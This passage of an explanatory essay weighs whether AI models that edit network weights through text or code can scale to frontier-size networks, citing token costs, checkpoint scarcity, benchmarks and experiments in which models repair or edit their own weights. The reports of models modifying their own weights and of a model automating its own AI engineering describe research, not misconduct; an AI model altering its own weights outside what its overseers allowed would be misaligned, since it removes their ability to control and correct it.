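A language model that writes weights as text reaches a limit much sooner. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude could write at most 64,000 tokens per reply, including its reasoning. That is enough for about 24,000 weights in the study's compact number format, so writing a trillion weights would take about 41 million replies.

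### Reading a trillion weights

Kundu found that printing the 13,586 weights of a game-playing network to three decimal places took 62,900 tokens. Printing the same values as integers, in thousandths, took 35,800 tokens, about 2.6 per weight.

A million-token context therefore holds about 380,000 weights. Reading a trillion weights once would take 2.6 trillion tokens and cost about $10 million at the study's price of $4 per million input tokens.

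A large laboratory could pay that once. Context length is the more serious limit, because a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would fill 44 contexts of a million tokens each. The model could never read a whole matrix at once, let alone two whose product matters.

Editing through code avoids both problems. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, the editing model works in a Python session where it can load any weight matrix by name and compute on it. Its code can process every weight, but the model can run code at most 300 times and receives at most 10,000 characters of output each time, or 3 million in total. If all of that output were weights in Kundu's compact format, the model would receive about 800,000 weights, less than a millionth of a trillion-weight network.

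In Kundu's experiment on editing language models, Claude used code to work on Qwen3.5-0.8B and the smaller Gemma 3 270M, and the API calls cost $8.48 in total. Pasting the Qwen model's weights into prompts just once would have cost about $8,400.

The editing model misses any information it doesn't compute. An experiment by Fan and colleagues shows both sides of this. They damaged a copy of a 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy and was told only that some values were corrupt.

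The model computed the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight for each matrix that writes into the hidden state. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 163 in the others. The model then capped unusually large weights in the damaged matrix, and in 19 others as a precaution. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues capped the weights in only the damaged matrix, accuracy was 55.0%.

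One well-chosen statistic was enough to find the fault, but it couldn't show that the large weights in the other 19 matrices were useful. Noise this strong is also easy to detect. A missing skill wouldn't show up as an outlier in a table of ratios, and nobody knows which statistic would reveal it.

Willison distinguishes reading raw weights from working through code. He reports that Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, called the MIT study misleading for combining the two. The distinction matters less for judging how far off improving a frontier-scale network is, since any method that works would count.

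### Too few frontier checkpoints to learn from

Generative models of checkpoints need checkpoints to train on. According to *Position*, Hugging Face has more than a million public checkpoints, and by 2025 the Llama family of language models alone had more than 22,000 LoRA adapters. Almost all of these are small networks, adapters or fine-tuned copies of a few base models.

Frontier-scale checkpoints are few because each takes an enormous amount of compute to train, and the leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret. The public ones differ in architecture, tokenizer, training data and optimizer, so together they would make a poor training collection. The generator GeoSANE learned from 103 vision models with about 38 billion weights in total. A single trillion-weight model has about 26 times as many weights but is only one example of a working network.

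A laboratory could use the many checkpoints it saves during one training run. That is how p-diff's developers got their collection, and its samples all came from a tiny region of weight space. The laboratory's many fine-tuned versions of each model are a more promising collection, though mainly for generating adapters.

Some methods don't need a collection of trained networks. The Tencent team trained its generator on the loss of the image model with the generated adapter attached, because collecting fine-tuned checkpoints would have made the method hard to scale. But this training takes more compute as the target network grows. Learned optimizers avoid that by training on tiny networks, but then work less well on big ones. Stacking, adapters and direct edits all start from one trained network, which is probably why they have been applied to the largest networks.

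### The ceiling set by ordinary training

Even with enough examples, most of these methods are designed to match what ordinary training already achieves. Generative models imitate the networks they were trained on, and growth methods are meant to match a network trained from scratch. Success at frontier scale would therefore save compute but would not produce a network more capable than the best training run does.

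Edits by language models have so far reached a similar level. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four frontier models examples of a task and asked them to edit a weaker model's weights so that it could do the task. The editors usually measured how putting the examples in the prompt shifts the weaker model's hidden state, then wrote that shift into the weights. The edited models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but less accurate when the wording of the task changed. When the editors couldn't write additional task examples of their own, only the strongest editor matched fine-tuning.

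The ceiling isn't absolute. A learned optimizer has no target to match, since meta-training lowers the loss as far as it can. *Position* argues that a generator trained on many runs can use patterns that no single run reveals, though it leaves open whether this can beat ordinary training.

Arithmetic is the clearest case above the ceiling. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote exact multiplication of numbers with up to 20 digits into two small models, although it could test them only on numbers with up to 6. The edited models scored 100.0% on problems of lengths that the original models couldn't handle and the agent had never tested. A LoRA adapter limited to the same number of training examples scored at most 2.1%. But multiplication has a known algorithm that the agent could translate into weights. The method should help most with skills that someone can write down exactly, and a frontier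 model has the least need for those in its weights because it can already run them as ordinary code.

AI already speeds up frontier development by writing code and running experiments, without working directly on individual weights. In September 2026, after trying OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space concluded that the company had a model able to automate much of its own AI engineering, though this is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement.

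### The case that the distance will close fast

Takehi and colleagues published their edit of a model with 0.8 billion weights on 2 November 2026. The paper by Fan and colleagues, dated 19 November, describes a model 34 times larger, with 27 billion weights, that edits itself. The two groups worked separately and the second chose a bigger model, so the increase isn't a trend, but it does show that size itself didn't stop them. Another increase by the same factor would reach about 900 billion weights.

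Hypernetworks have also been applied to larger models. Text-to-LoRA generated adapters for models with up to 8 billion weights in 2025, and the Tencent system generated them for a model with 80 billion in 2026.

Larger models are also better editors. Fan and colleagues gave four sizes of the same model family the same task and tools:

- The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and most of its code failed.
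- The one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights. None of its edited versions solved a single problem, and it withdrew them all at the end.
- The one with 9 billion also tried noise, and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.
- The one with 27 billion compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, tested its edits and dropped those that failed.

This evidence comes from one model family, with only one or two sessions per size, but it fits *WeightBench*, where the larger Claude models scored higher overall. If editing skill keeps growing with size, the strongest models should be much better at editing than a model with 27 billion weights.

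Some edits also take no more code for a huge network than for a small one. The best edit by the 27-billion-weight model, for example, took a few lines that raised one bias by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. Even if Goedecke is right that a good human researcher could have repaired the looping model, a laboratory could run thousands of copies of a model that does the same work, but it couldn't hire thousands of such researchers at short notice.

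### The case that it will not

The gain shrank as the target got larger. Astra's edit added 40 points to the small model's mathematics score, and the 27-billion-weight model's edit added 6.6 points to its own score. In both cases fewer answers ran out of tokens, so both edits seem to have removed an obstacle. Frontier models probably have fewer obstacles of this kind left, because their developers test for them and have good reason to fix them in training. Neither study compared its edit with fine-tuning on the same practice problems.

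Testing also takes more compute at larger scale. When the 27-billion-weight model could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer, tests were so slow that it ran only a few and withdrew its edit. With answers capped at 4,096 tokens, it ran more tests and found an edit that helped. Each test of a frontier-scale network would take far more compute, and these editors depend on tests because the first edits they try usually don't work.

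*WeightBench* limits testing and bans gradients. On its scale of 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 at writing small networks from scratch, but 0.404 at repairing existing ones and 0.207 at compressing them without data. Some tasks ask for an infeasible edit, and the right response is to refuse. On these, the three Claude models scored about 0.5, which is what guessing would give, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. All these scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic audit flagged count as zero until a person reviews them. Still, an editor that can't distinguish a blocked skill from a missing one would waste many of its tests on a frontier model.

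For about half of the benchmark's 42 tasks, the reference solution uses access that the agents don't have, such as gradients. A rival method has to beat backpropagation, which gives a slope for every weight, even in a trillion-weight network. An editor that reads summaries gets only a few thousand numbers back from the code it writes.

Rivadeneira Quintero says the agent-written modules don't make the model better in general. For three of the five main tasks, the agent also had a manual of designs that had worked in earlier sessions. Some modules lost accuracy when the wording of the task changed, and 5 of 50 sessions reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module. Adding skills one at a time could fill known gaps in a frontier model, but broad improvement would take a very large number of modules.

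The history of older methods is a reason not to extrapolate from one month of good results. Learned optimizers have been in development since at least 2016 and learned growth maps since 2023. Both had strong early results on small networks, but for their largest training runs developers chose Muon and stacking, which people can write in a few lines.
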